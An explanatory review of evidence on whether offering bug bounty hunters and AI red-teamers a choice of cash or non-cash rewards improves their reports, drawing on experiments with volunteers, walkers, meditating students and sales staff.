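# Letting bug hunters and AI red-teamers choose between cash and non-cash rewards: does it improve their reports?

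## How bounties and red-teaming contests reward reports, and why choice might matter

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by a company or public body to reward outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports that Netscape pioneered the idea in 1995 and that Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run their own programmes. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also adopted bounties, alongside red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. AI red-teamers often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has tried to block.

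Programmes usually pay cash, but they also give non-cash rewards such as public credit, access to models or staff, merchandise, a donation to charity, or the right to publish. The programme normally chooses the reward. Contributors might send more or better reports if they could choose it themselves, but no randomised test of this inside a bounty programme had been published as of December 2026. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on choice of reward in other kinds of work, bounty programmes that changed their rewards, and the terms that AI companies set.

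### From submission to reward

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in handling a report. A researcher finds a flaw and submits a report, reviewers check it, the company fixes the flaws they confirm, and the programme pays according to its published policy. In the first check, called triage, reviewers decide whether the reported flaw is real, new, serious and in scope, meaning that the programme has agreed to consider that system and that type of flaw.

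On HackerOne, one of the largest platforms hosting such programmes, a report that leads to a fix ends with the status "Resolved". Others end as "Informative" (useful, but needing no action), "Not Applicable", "Duplicate" or "Spam". Bugcrowd, a rival platform, requires that a triager or the programme's owner can reproduce the bug, and only the first person to report it earns cash. At Google, one report can lead to several separate bugs for product teams to fix, but most reports lead to none, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Google's reviewers then set the final payment and can raise or lower it for the quality of the write-up.

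A bounty pays for every valid new finding, with no fixed number of winners. A contest sets its prizes in advance and awards them by rank, or to the first person who reaches a stated goal. The two can overlap. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, gives the example of Square, a payments company that hid a "flag" in its own systems and offered $1,000 to whoever found it, as part of its ordinary bounty programme.

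The organisers also have different goals. Those running a bounty programme want the largest total of useful findings, whereas those running a one-prize contest want the best single entry, as Jo (2020) points out in *Hackers' self-selection in crowdsourced bug bounty programs*. A reward that attracts fifty competent but unremarkable contributors could therefore be very useful in a bounty programme and almost useless in a one-prize contest. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, adds that a company owes no bounty for a flaw its own staff find first, while an ordinary contest rewards the best outside entry whatever the staff have done. Unlike most contestants, bounty hunters could also exploit a flaw instead of reporting it.

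### Four measures of report quality

"Better reports" can mean at least four things.

The confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability. Laszka and colleagues, whose HackerOne data date from January 2016, cite invalid rates of 35% to 55% across platforms. In Zheng and colleagues' collection of 9,942 HackerOne reports, 86% were valid, but the collection contains only reports that the parties made public, which are unlikely to be typical. Duplicates also complicate the count, because they can describe a real flaw without giving the company new information.

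The confirmed rate also depends partly on who is reporting. Zheng and colleagues paired reports that had similar content but different verdicts, and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases. Changing the reward might therefore raise the confirmed rate a little if it attracted well-known researchers, even if the reports were no better.

Google's reviewers keep three records, which Wang and colleagues analyse separately. The tier describes where the flaw sits, with Tier 0 for domains of global impact. The severity score describes how much damage an attack using the flaw could do. A serious attack on an unimportant system would therefore get a high severity score but be placed in a less important tier. Reviewers also give a merit mark to reports of exceptional quality.

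Reproducibility and clarity concern whether a reviewer can follow the report and get the same result. Good writing used to be a fair sign of good work, but it is a much weaker one now because AI tools can produce a tidy, conventional report of a flaw that does not exist. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as working out whether a well-structured report describes anything real. Automated screening had the same trouble in 2025. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from that year, accepted about 72% of the invalid reports it saw, though newer models may do better. For jailbreak reports, one successful attempt may not be enough to show a dependable weakness, because a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs.

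Demanding stricter proof also has drawbacks. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a case from GitGuardian, a security company that reported leaked private keys. Triagers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation, which GitGuardian could have produced only by carrying out an actual attack.

The last measure is triage hours per valid finding, which is the total time reviewers spend, including on worthless reports, divided by the number of valid findings. It reflects the programme's workload better than the confirmed rate does, because a bad report can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon to dismiss.

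An invented programme shows how the four can disagree. Suppose it changes its rewards and compares the month before with the month after.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 60 | |
| Valid findings | 20 | 18 | |
| Confirmed rate | 20% | 30% | Better |
| Valid findings rated High or Critical | 8 | 4 | Worse |
| Valid findings reproduced at the first attempt | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | Better |
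| Hours spent on each invalid report | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| Hours spent on each valid report | 3 | 2.5 | |
| Total triage hours | 100 | 108 | |
| Triage hours per valid finding | 5 | 6 | Worse |

The confirmed rate rises because most of the careless reports are gone. But the remaining invalid reports are more polished and take three times as long to reject, so reviewing takes longer overall. Half of the serious findings have also disappeared. A manager who looked only at the confirmed rate would miss both problems and consider the change a success.

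Oyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore a similar conflict, in which rules such as deposits or compulsory demonstrations of the flaw make reporting more burdensome. These rules reduce the number of researchers but don't affect attackers, who never use the platform. In the model's main numerical case, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. If processing reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units, because attackers get to more of the flaws first. If triage is moderately costly, the savings from handling fewer reports and the losses to attackers nearly cancel (14.95 against 15.01), and beyond a threshold the company gains from having fewer reports. That result assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged when the rules tighten. Although it comes from a model rather than measurements, it is a good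 reason to count serious flaws found as well as hours saved.

### Menus, assigned rewards and bundles

A reward menu offers two or more rewards, and the contributor picks one. An assigned reward is one the programme chooses. A bundle is several rewards given together. Bugcrowd normally gives a bundle. In a programme that pays cash, the first person to report a critical bug gets the money and 40 points, which count towards their public standing on the platform.

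The distinction matters because contributors can usually receive both credit and cash. If a programme that already gives both asks contributors to choose one, it adds a choice but also takes away a reward. The number of reports could fall, and that would be little evidence of whether people like choosing. Moving from cash alone to "cash or early access to a model" adds a choice while keeping the old reward available.

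If a contributor first sees the menu of rewards when the programme accepts a report, the menu cannot have influenced the effort behind that report, because the work is already done. If the programme announced the menu beforehand, the contributor could work with a favourite option in mind, even though they choose later. Because the report might not succeed, the added value of that option must be weighted by the chance of success. For a contributor with a one-in-five chance, a reward worth $300 more to them adds only $60 to the expected value of trying.

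The evidence gives little reason to expect that a surprise reward would create goodwill and so improve later reports. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 800 online workers to four pay schemes for a spot-the-difference task. Higher pay brought better work, but an unexpected bonus did no significantly better than a high base payment. The workers seem to have responded to what they expected to earn and not to have worked harder out of gratitude. This is suggestive at most, because hunting for vulnerabilities is much harder and less predictable than spotting differences in pictures.

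### Why a menu could help

The simplest reason choice might matter is that people value rewards differently, and a menu lets each of them take the one they like best without the programme having to guess. This sorting also affects who takes part. Jo distinguishes between the effort a reward draws from a given person and the kind of person it attracts, and a menu could work through either. Wang and colleagues suggest that bounty hunters are broadly either professionals, for whom the work is a major source of income, or incidental researchers, who find a flaw by chance while using a product or who hunt as a hobby. A student who wants a publishable result and a professional with rent to pay could reasonably want different rewards from the same programme.

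Another possibility is an effect of choosing, where having a choice changes people's effort regardless of which reward they pick. The psychological argument is that choosing gives people a sense of control, which makes them more motivated.

These two explanations are hard to tell apart. Someone who picks cash from a menu has had a choice, but is also likely to especially want cash. Comparing such people with everyone who was assigned cash therefore mixes sorting with the effect of choosing. Riedl, Füller and colleagues come closest to separating the two in *Cash or Non-Cash?* (2024), which studied contests for ideas rather than bug reports. In one experiment, they randomly assigned participants to a fixed prize (cash or a charity donation) or a choice of prize. Choice improved the quality of ideas but did not increase the time people spent on them. When they repeated the experiment with gig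 workers focused on earning income, hardly anyone wanted a non-cash prize, and offering a choice brought no benefit.

Riedl and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from sorting, since any effect of choosing itself should have appeared even among people who all wanted cash. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because gig workers differ from the earlier volunteers in many ways and may care less about feeling in control of a short online task.

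The third reason is that some rewards are worth more to the recipient than they cost to provide. Suppose that early access to a model costs a company $200 in staff time and computing, and a researcher values it at $1,000. If the company offers a choice of $800 or access, the researcher takes access and is $200 better off than with the cash, while the company saves $600. If the cash option were $1,500, the researcher would take the money, and offering the choice would change nothing. The gain depends on finding rewards that some contributors prefer to the cash on offer, and merchandise may not be one of them.

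### Why a menu could fail

Perhaps nearly everyone would choose cash. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 bug hunters to rate the benefits of the work and turned the ratings into a "worth" score for each benefit. Money scored highest (0.191), learning second (0.170) and non-monetary rewards last (0.013). In their statistical model, the chance that a hunter rates one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of both scores, so a hunter would rate money above non-monetary rewards about 94% of the time.

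That number is discouraging for anyone planning a menu of rewards, but "non-monetary rewards" in the survey meant things like merchandise, hardware and subscriptions. The same hunters might value access to an unreleased model, or to the people who built it, as a chance to learn or as a career step, and both of those scored far higher. In follow-up interviews with 24 hunters, five were content with merchandise in place of money and three with a boost to their reputation. There may be a minority worth catering for, and a programme that still offered cash would not need to lose the others.

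Crowding out occurs when offering payment reduces a person's own motivation. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) gives the standard economic account. In its model, people do good deeds because they care about the cause, want the reward, and want to look generous rather than greedy, to others or to themselves. Onlookers see the deed but not the reason for it, so payment makes the deed weaker evidence of generosity, which removes part of the motive for doing it.

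In the simplest version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the weight that onlookers put on generosity when they interpret a good deed is 1/(1 + θ²y²). Here y is the rate of payment, and θ measures how much people differ in their desire for money compared with how much they differ in their concern for the cause. With no payment, the weight is 1. With θ at 0.2 and a payment rate of 5, it drops to a half. Payment also attracts people who want money, so total contributions can rise or fall. In one example they plot, where people care a great deal about looking generous, the average contribution is 48 units with no payment and about 40 at a payment rate of 7. It returns to 48 only when the rate is close to 13, so a small payment can produce lower contributions than no payment.

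In 2005, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the $7 to a cancer charity. Men showed no comparable drop when offered payment. The charity option gave people a small choice of rewards, and for women it appears to have reversed the drop that payment caused.

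Bénabou and Tirole also show why this remedy may not work. Suppose some people care nothing for their image and others care about it enormously. The first group always keeps the money, so anyone who publicly gives it up is revealed as caring about appearances and earns no credit for generosity. The second group does better by taking the cash and blending in. Adding the charitable option then achieves nothing, because nobody uses it.

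It is uncertain how far this applies to bug bounties. Professional hunters expect to be paid, and few of their peers would think less of them for it. Crowding out looks more plausible among volunteers and occasional reporters, particularly when a programme that used to offer only thanks starts paying small sums. Programmes that paid no money have been common, making up about half of those that Laszka and colleagues studied.

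People who put in little effort may still pick whichever reward is easiest to win. If cash requires a confirmed, serious flaw but a mention on a public thank-you page requires only a plausible report, the page is likely to attract mass submissions. This behaviour already occurs without a choice of rewards. In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who send in many weak reports hoping that a few will pay. Requiring the same standard of proof for every reward would remove the easy option.

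Offering a choice of rewards could bring in more reports but lower the share that are confirmed. Jo followed 156 HackerOne programmes from 2015 to 2019 and found that programmes with more detailed terms attracted more participants, but weaker ones on average. The best hackers were not especially drawn to those programmes. A choice of rewards adds detail to a programme's terms, so it might have a similar effect.

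## An experiment in which volunteers chose how to be paid

*Choice over Payment Schemes and Worker Effort* (Abel and Burger, 2022) is the closest published test of choice over payment that also measured the quality of the work. Abel and Burger asked volunteers to write short non-partisan letters urging people to vote in the 2020 US presidential election, and let some of them choose when they would be paid.

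The two economists recruited 957 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to fill in a paid survey. At the end they asked whether each person would also volunteer to write a letter, which would take about five minutes. They did not mention extra pay. About 45% agreed, and the economists randomly divided 418 of these volunteers among four offers:

- no payment;
- $1.50 after submitting the letter (pay on completion);
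- $1.50 that same day, which the volunteer could keep without ever writing (pay up front);
- a choice between pay on completion and pay up front.

Two days later all four groups received a link and had two days to use it. The instructions set no requirements for length or content, and nobody's payment depended on how good the letter was.

### More letters, of the same quality

| Offer | Wrote a letter | Average time spent | Persuasiveness (1 to 10) | Cost per extra letter |
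|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 42% | 269 seconds | 5.9 | |
| Pay on completion | 59% | 349 seconds | 6.7 | $5.21 |
| Pay up front | 60% | 291 seconds | 6.2 | $8.33 |
| Choice of the two | 77% | 349 seconds | 6.6 | $3.99 |

Each payment on its own raised completion by 17 or 18 percentage points. Letting volunteers choose how to be paid raised it by 35 points, although the sum on offer was the same. The gap of about 18 points between choice and pay on completion is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but its size is uncertain because each group had only about 100 people (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 30 points).

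To measure quality, Abel and Burger had 315 other people, who knew nothing about the experiment, each rate how convincing four letters were. Volunteers who had a choice wrote more convincing letters than unpaid volunteers and spent longer on them, but they were level on both measures with volunteers assigned to pay on completion. They did somewhat better than those assigned to pay up front, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level on either measure. Bounty programmes already pay on completion, and compared with that arrangement, choice produced more work of about the same standard.

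About two-thirds of the choice group took the money up front. Anyone who cared only about money would have done so, because it was the same sum, sooner and with no conditions. Of those who took it up front, 76% still finished the letter, compared with 79% of those who chose to wait for payment.

Each cost figure is the total paid to a group divided by the number of letters it produced beyond the unpaid group's. Choice was cheapest at $3.99, even including payments to people who took the money and wrote nothing. (The paper's introduction gives their share of the choice group as 8%, but its results imply about 16%.) For an organisation that currently pays on completion, switching to a choice would cost about $51 more per 100 volunteers and bring in 18 more letters. Each additional letter would cost a little under $3, about twice the $1.50 it pays per letter now.

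Abel and Burger also described the design to 52 researchers in fields such as psychology and behavioural economics, and asked them to predict the results. Their forecasts for pay up front were close, but they overestimated the effect of pay on completion by about 9 points and underestimated the effect of choice by about 11, so on average they expected choice to do slightly worse than pay on completion. They also expected little difference in quality between the groups.

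In the trial's public registration, *Paying for good intentions?* (2020), Abel and Burger planned for 800 participants, nearly twice as many as they got. They also listed word count as a measure of quality, but the main results of the paper, *Choice over Payment Schemes and Worker Effort*, leave it out. The paper was still under revision in July 2025, according to Abel's CV, and IZA, the institute that released the working version, now lists it as published in the journal *Experimental Economics*. No direct replication appears to exist.

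### The explanation from autonomy

Abel and Burger explain the result with an extension of Bénabou and Tirole's model of good deeds. In their version, a volunteer writes the letter if the benefits outweigh the time and trouble it takes, κ. The benefits under every offer include the volunteer's own concern for the cause, p, and a small gain in reputation, m, which is the same for everyone in the model. Each offer also adds a benefit of its own.

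| Offer | The volunteer writes if |
|---|---|
| No payment | p + m > κ |
| Pay on completion | p + m + π > κ |
| Pay up front | p + m + r + g > κ |
| Choice, having picked pay on completion | p + m + π + a > κ |
| Choice, having picked pay up front | p + m + r + g + a > κ |

The term π is the payment. It drops out when the money comes up front, because the volunteer keeps it whether or not they write. That leaves r, the wish to return a favour; g, the guilt of taking the money and not writing; and a, autonomy, the sense of control that choosing is supposed to give. This last term comes from self-determination theory, a leading psychological account of motivation.

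The model assumes that concern for the cause is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so adding 0.1 to the benefits brings in another 10% of volunteers. On that scale, the payment was worth about 0.17, favour and guilt together about 0.18, and autonomy between 0.16 and 0.20. Being allowed to choose was apparently worth about as much as the $1.50. But autonomy is the model's only term for the choice group's extra letters, so its estimate would also include the effect of anything else that helped this group.

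Evidence for autonomy would have to come from elsewhere, and Abel and Burger look for it in a survey of people who had finished their letters. The results cover 159 of them.

Volunteers assigned to pay on completion were the most likely to say they wrote for the money, and those assigned to pay up front were the most likely to say they were returning a favour. The choice group was less likely to mention money than the first group and less likely to mention a favour than the second. Most finishers said they would have felt guilty about not writing. The unpaid group averaged 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other groups averaged 0.3 to 1.3 points lower, so paying up front did not seem to add the guilt that the model allows for. Abel and Burger conclude that choice probably worked by giving people a sense of ownership of the task.

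This is an argument by elimination, since the paper reports no direct measure of autonomy. The survey also left out everyone who didn't write a letter, and its answers are noisy, since 22% of the unpaid group gave compensation as a reason for writing.

### Sorting could produce the same numbers

Suppose that 42% of volunteers will write a letter whether they are paid up front or on completion, 17% will write only if paid on completion, 18% will write only if paid up front, and 23% will never write. If everyone is paid on completion, 59% will write, and if everyone is paid up front, 60% will. If volunteers can choose, and know which arrangement will get them to write, 42 + 17 + 18 = 77% will write. Abel and Burger observed this same rate, which could therefore arise even if being given a choice does not itself motivate anyone to write.

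This is an extreme case, because it assumes that nobody would respond to both kinds of payment and that everyone chooses correctly. If 10% of volunteers would have responded to both, perfect sorting would bring completion to only 67%, and something else would have to explain the other 10 points.

Abel and Burger think sorting is unlikely. They measured some personality traits in the first survey, and their model predicts that people who feel strongly about returning favours will prefer to be paid up front. But these people were 7 points less likely to choose this, and people prone to guilt were 10 points less likely. The choice of payment also didn't depend on how much people favoured immediate rewards over later ones, as it might have if volunteers were using pay on completion to make themselves follow through. These estimates are imprecise, and the survey may not have measured the traits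 that matter. Abel and Burger don't report which payment people in the assigned groups would have preferred, which would be the most direct evidence.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that offering the choice raised completion, but weak evidence about why. The reason matters when designing a reward menu. If volunteers responded to the autonomy of choosing, almost any choice might help, including one between two similar cash payments. But if completion rose because volunteers could pick the reward that suited them, a menu helps only when its options suit different people.

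Sorting also complicates the comparison of quality, because readers could rate only finished letters. The choice group's average includes letters from people who would have written nothing under pay on completion. Suppose these extra writers made up 18 of every 77 and averaged 6.0. The other 59 would then have averaged about 6.8, slightly above the 6.7 for pay on completion, and choice would have improved their work a little. If the extra writers were unusually keen and averaged 7.5, the others would have averaged only 6.3, and choice would have made their work worse. The finishers in each group were similar in age, education, income and politics, which is mildly reassuring, but these traits are a poor guide to how well people write.

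### From letters to vulnerability reports

The experiment is a poor guide to bug bounties. Both options were money, so it cannot show how people would respond to a choice between cash and credit or access. One option was payment before any work, which ordinary bounties don't offer. The volunteers had also agreed to write before they heard about the payment, so the offer could only affect whether they kept their word. A bounty programme announces its rewards in advance, partly to attract people who would otherwise do something else.

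Nearly anyone could also finish the task in five minutes. Volunteers who didn't write a letter had mostly forgotten or not bothered, and a choice of payment might well help with that, but a bug hunter who has spent a week on a system without finding anything has a different problem. Extra reports, unlike extra letters, also need triage. A 30% rise in submissions at unchanged quality, which is roughly what choice achieved over pay on completion, would mean about 30% more work for reviewers.

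The finding most plausibly applies to people who have already signed up, much as the volunteers in the experiment had. Follow-through is a real problem among invited red-teamers, for example, some of whom accept a place and then submit nothing.

### Choice and motivation in 41 earlier studies

Psychologists have studied choice for much longer, mostly by letting people choose what to work on or how to do it. Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined 41 North American studies from 1974 to 2004 in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (2008). The main outcome was intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. Experimenters often measured it by seeing whether participants continued the task when left alone after the session.

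Choice increased intrinsic motivation by 0.30 standard deviations, so the average person who had a choice was more motivated than about 62% of those who did not. It also increased effort by 0.22 standard deviations and performance by 0.32, although most studies of effort measured it only by asking people how hard they had tried.

These averages are probably too high for the adults who report vulnerabilities. The effect on motivation was 0.25 for adults and 0.55 for children. It was also twice as large in published studies (0.41) as in unpublished ones (0.20), which suggests that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. When Patall and colleagues adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the overall effect fell from 0.30 to 0.21.

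The result for the letters looks large by comparison. The rise in completion from 59% to 77% is roughly 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, about double what Patall and colleagues found for effort or for the effect of a single choice on motivation. This comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but it is a reason to expect a smaller effect if someone repeats the experiment with more people.

When studies included a reward, the effect of choice on motivation depended on whether participants chose the reward itself, which matters for bounties. In some studies, participants chose their task but received a separate reward they had not chosen. In one from 1974, students chose between a word puzzle and a mathematical decoding task, and some of them were also paid for their performance. In studies like this, choice had no effect on motivation (−0.01). When people chose the reward, the effect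 was 0.35, the same as in studies with no reward.

Patall and colleagues had expected rewards to weaken the effect of choice, because a reward can make people feel controlled by someone else. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covered 128 studies, had already found that paying people for completing a task reduced their later willingness to do it unpaid by 0.36 standard deviations. Choosing the reward may restore some of people's sense of control.

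If the same pattern held in a bounty programme, letting researchers choose which product to test for a fixed payment would do little for their motivation, while letting them choose the reward might do more. But each of the two figures is based on only five samples, and the results for chosen rewards vary widely. One study with 24 adults found an effect of 0.83, while another, in which 60 children chose a book as their reward, found about 0.1. The comparison also covers only intrinsic motivation, because Patall and colleagues had too few studies to repeat it for performance. A professional bug hunter's willingness to continue unpaid may have little to do with the quality of a paid report.

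Even these studies don't fully separate the effect of choosing from sorting. The better ones used a "yoked" design, in which each person without a choice got what someone in the choice group had picked. Both groups then got the same mix of tasks or rewards, but only the choice group got the ones they wanted. The best evidence that choosing matters in itself comes from trivial choices, such as which icon represents the player in a mathematics game, because getting the preferred option should make little practical difference. These choices had the largest effect, at 0.59. But many of those studies also gave people several choices in a row, which was also associated with larger effects.

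By contrast, a more recent experiment by Li, Zhang and Zhu (2023), *The Hidden Costs of Choice in the Labor Market*, found a drawback to choice. It let workers choose between pay schemes with and without a corporate social responsibility component. Workers were significantly less likely to take the job when they chose a scheme themselves than when the experimenters assigned them the same one.

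## Experiments with menus of harder and easier targets

A menu can help an organiser who cannot tell how capable each contributor is, even if having a choice does not increase motivation. The organiser offers a hard target with high pay and an easier one with lower pay, and contributors choose based on what they know about themselves. Economists call this screening. It works only if nobody does better by taking the option meant for someone else, a condition known as incentive compatibility.

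### A worked example with two bug hunters

Suppose a company wants reports from an expert and an occasional bug hunter but cannot tell which is which. Each has time to look for one flaw this month, either moderate or serious. A moderate flaw is worth $500 to the company and a serious one $1,500. The search takes each hunter a different amount of time and effort.

| | Occasional hunter | Expert |
|---|---|---|
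| Cost of finding a moderate flaw | $180 | $40 |
| Cost of finding a serious flaw | $2,000 | $600 |

If the company could tell the two hunters apart, it could pay the occasional hunter $200 for a moderate flaw and the expert $620 for a serious one. But if both hunters could choose either reward, the expert would gain $160 from the moderate flaw and only $20 from the serious one, so both would look for moderate flaws. Raising the reward for the serious flaw to $800 would increase the expert's gain from it to $200, enough to make it the better choice. The occasional hunter would still lose $1,200 by attempting it.

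| Offer | What the company receives | Rewards paid | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for a moderate flaw | Two moderate flaws | $400 | $600 |
| $620 for a serious flaw | One serious flaw | $620 | $880 |
| Menu of $200 and $620 | Two moderate flaws | $400 | $600 |
| Menu of $200 and $800 | One of each | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In general, let W be the reward and C the cost of earning it. The menu sorts people correctly if two conditions hold:

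- For the expert, W(serious) − C(serious) must be at least W(moderate) − C(moderate). Here, 800 − 600 is more than 200 − 40.
- For the occasional hunter, W(moderate) − C(moderate) must be at least W(serious) − C(serious). Here, 200 − 180 is more than 800 − 2,000.

The expert's condition is harder to meet, because capable people are far more tempted by easy targets than everyone else is by hard ones. The company therefore has to pay the expert $180 more than it would if it could recognise experts. This extra cost can make a menu worse than rewarding serious flaws alone, as it would if a moderate flaw were worth only $350 and the menu's net benefit fell to $850.

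### Step targets in India

Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, tested a menu of this kind with 6,882 adults in the Indian city of Coimbatore who had, or were at high risk of, diabetes or high blood pressure. An earlier programme had paid people to walk 10,000 steps a day, but more than half of its payments went on walking they would have done anyway. Giving active people higher targets could reduce that waste, but if every target paid the same, they would have good reason to ask for a low one.

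Participants wore pedometers for six days and then began a four-week programme. The two economists randomly divided them into several groups, including these three:

- The menu group chose between 10,000 steps a day for 16 rupees, 12,000 for 18 rupees and 14,000 for 20 rupees.
- The fixed-target group received 20 rupees (about $0.29) for each day they walked 12,000 steps.
- The monitoring group had pedometers and encouragement but no payment for reaching a target.

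In BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a research brief from a University of Chicago economics institute, the monitoring group walked an average of 7,192 steps a day, the fixed-target group 7,720 and the menu group 8,140. The fixed target added 528 steps and the menu added another 420, which made the effect of the incentives 80% larger. Average payments were 5.9 rupees a day with the fixed target and 6.3 with the menu, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The version published in *Econometrica* (2026) reports the same 80% gain.

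The 80% is a rough estimate. The 2023 analysis put the menu's advantage at 414 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 810. The percentage is relative to the effect of the fixed target, which is also uncertain because the monitoring group had only about 200 people. "No added cost" refers to payments to participants. Designing and running the menu cost between 0.11 and 1.01 rupees per 100 additional steps, according to *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

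The evidence that the menu worked by sorting people is stronger here than in the letter-writing experiment. Among the least active fifth of participants, 80% chose the lowest target, compared with 20% of the most active fifth. These choices suited them, because when Dizon-Ross and Zucker assigned targets at random, the gain from having the high target instead of the low one was nearly 1,200 steps larger for the most active third than for the least active third. The menu group also walked 343 steps more than a comparison group given the same mix of targets at random, although this estimate is less certain (p = 0.06).

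Another group also got the target they picked, but their menu paid 20 rupees whichever one they chose. They walked only 98 steps more than the fixed-target group. More of the active participants chose the low target when it paid as much as the others. The gap between the two menus is not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but it suggests the rising payments mattered more than being able to choose. Dizon-Ross and Zucker also looked for signs that choosing itself made people walk more and found none.

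### Meditation plans in Amsterdam

In *Should Individuals Choose Their Own Incentives?*, Woerner, Romagnoli and colleagues (2025) paid students to meditate and found that a well-designed menu can still reduce effort. According to their 2021 working paper, they offered 499 students at the University of Amsterdam a short online meditation session every day for 36 days. One plan paid €2 per session. The other paid €8 for every three consecutive days, so a student who never missed a day would earn €96 on the streak plan and €72 on the daily plan. The researchers gave some students no payment, assigned others to a plan at random, and let the rest choose.

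| Group | Average sessions completed |
|---|---|
| No payment | 11.5 |
| Assigned to the daily plan | 22.7 |
| Assigned to the streak plan | 22.7 |
| Allowed to choose | 18.8 |

Students who could choose between the daily and streak plans completed about four fewer sessions than those who could not (p = 0.004). The whole difference came from the 44% who chose the daily plan, who averaged 13.1 sessions, not significantly more than students who received no money. Those who chose the streak plan did about as well as students assigned to either plan.

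As predicted, students who chose the streak plan scored higher on a combined measure of motivation and meditation goals than those who chose the daily plan. The difference was only about a third of a standard deviation, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

But weak sorting cannot explain the loss. About 57% of the students assigned to a plan were on the streak plan, as were 56% of those who chose their plan, so students choosing at random should have done as well as the assigned students. Only systematically bad choices would have made them do worse, and the evidence suggests the opposite. Woerner and colleagues infer that choosing itself discouraged some students.

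Woerner and colleagues suggest that picking the easier plan led students to see themselves as people who would not meditate much. The loss occurred only among the roughly 80% who did not already meditate, whose view of themselves would have been the least settled. Students given a choice also expected to complete fewer sessions on the daily plan than students assigned to it (25.7 compared with 29.8). The lower figure includes guesses from those who had picked the streak plan. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the explanation is tentative. Students liked having a choice, and 86% wanted to choose again, so a programme that judged its menu by asking contributors whether they liked it could badly misread the effect.

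### Sales targets at two large companies

In *Self-Selected Sales Incentives*, Bommaraju and Hohenberg (2018) tested menus on people doing their ordinary jobs. *In Sales Force Incentives, Give Choice a Chance*, an account from the Texas McCombs business school, describes a month-long contest among 580 sales managers at car dealerships. Half had the manufacturer's existing plan, which paid $4,000 for selling 10% more than in the previous three months. The others could choose that target, a lower one or a higher one.

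| Increase over past sales | Bonus |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 |
| 20% | $8,000 |

Managers who could choose their targets sold an average of six more cars (13%), and a second contest six months later had nearly identical results. In a similar trial with 204 call-centre workers at a telecommunications company, those who chose their targets sold $3,295 more on average. Both companies paid about the same in total bonuses as under their usual plans. Bommaraju and Hohenberg report a 25% gain in *How to Drive Sales Performance with 1 Easy Fix* but don't break it down by company.

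The car-dealership result does not isolate the effect of choice, because the menu also gave struggling managers a target they could reach and strong ones a reason to continue past 10%. A bonus table that paid all three amounts automatically might have produced much of the same gain. The largest improvements came from employees with low or erratic past sales, which fits this explanation, but Bommaraju and Hohenberg also think people commit more strongly to goals they have chosen.

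The researchers tried to separate the possible causes in online experiments. Texas McCombs reports that in one experiment, 600 people chose targets for counting zeros in columns of numbers. Participants worked harder if missing the target meant no bonus than if it meant a smaller one. Choice and a challenging but achievable target also helped.

### Why the results differ

The studies compared their menus with different alternatives. The Amsterdam study used a random mix of the same two plans, so almost the only advantage its menu could have was matching people to plans better. The India study mainly used one medium target for everyone, and the car dealership study used one target with no reward above or below it. Those two comparisons left more room for improvement.

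The options in India were also easier to tell apart. Someone who normally walks 6,000 steps a day can see that 14,000 is unrealistic. The better meditation plan was much less obvious. If a student completes each day's session with probability q, the daily plan earns an average of €2q a day. A three-day streak takes an average of (1 + q + q²)/q³ days to complete, so the streak plan earns an average of €8q³/(1 + q + q²) a day. The plans earn the same when q is about 0.77, or about 28 sessions out of 36. This calculation assumes that each day is independent, which isn't true of real habits, but it shows how accurately students had to predict their own behaviour.

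Students who could choose a plan expected to complete 27 sessions on average, close to the point where the plans pay the same, but they completed 19. Students assigned to the daily plan also fell about seven sessions short of their expectations, so overconfidence doesn't explain why those with a choice did worse than the assigned students. It may explain why the sorting was so weak. Walking is much more familiar, and Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that people who chose a target before they had worn a pedometer sorted about as well as those who had worn one for at least six days.

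In all three studies, the harder option offered more money to those who could manage it. When a menu doesn't do this, people may choose options that are worse for the organiser. Woerner and colleagues discuss an earlier walking experiment that offered a choice between a steady rate and a larger reward with a penalty for failure. The people who chose the steady rate were the ones who would have walked considerably more with the penalty. They had no reason to risk losing money just to make themselves walk further.

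### What this implies for a bounty menu

Many bounty programmes already offer a menu of harder and easier targets, because they pay more for serious flaws and let hunters decide what to look for. In the worked example, that would be enough to produce the right result. Hunters don't have to announce a target in advance, and an expert who looks for a serious flaw but finds a moderate one still gets a smaller reward.

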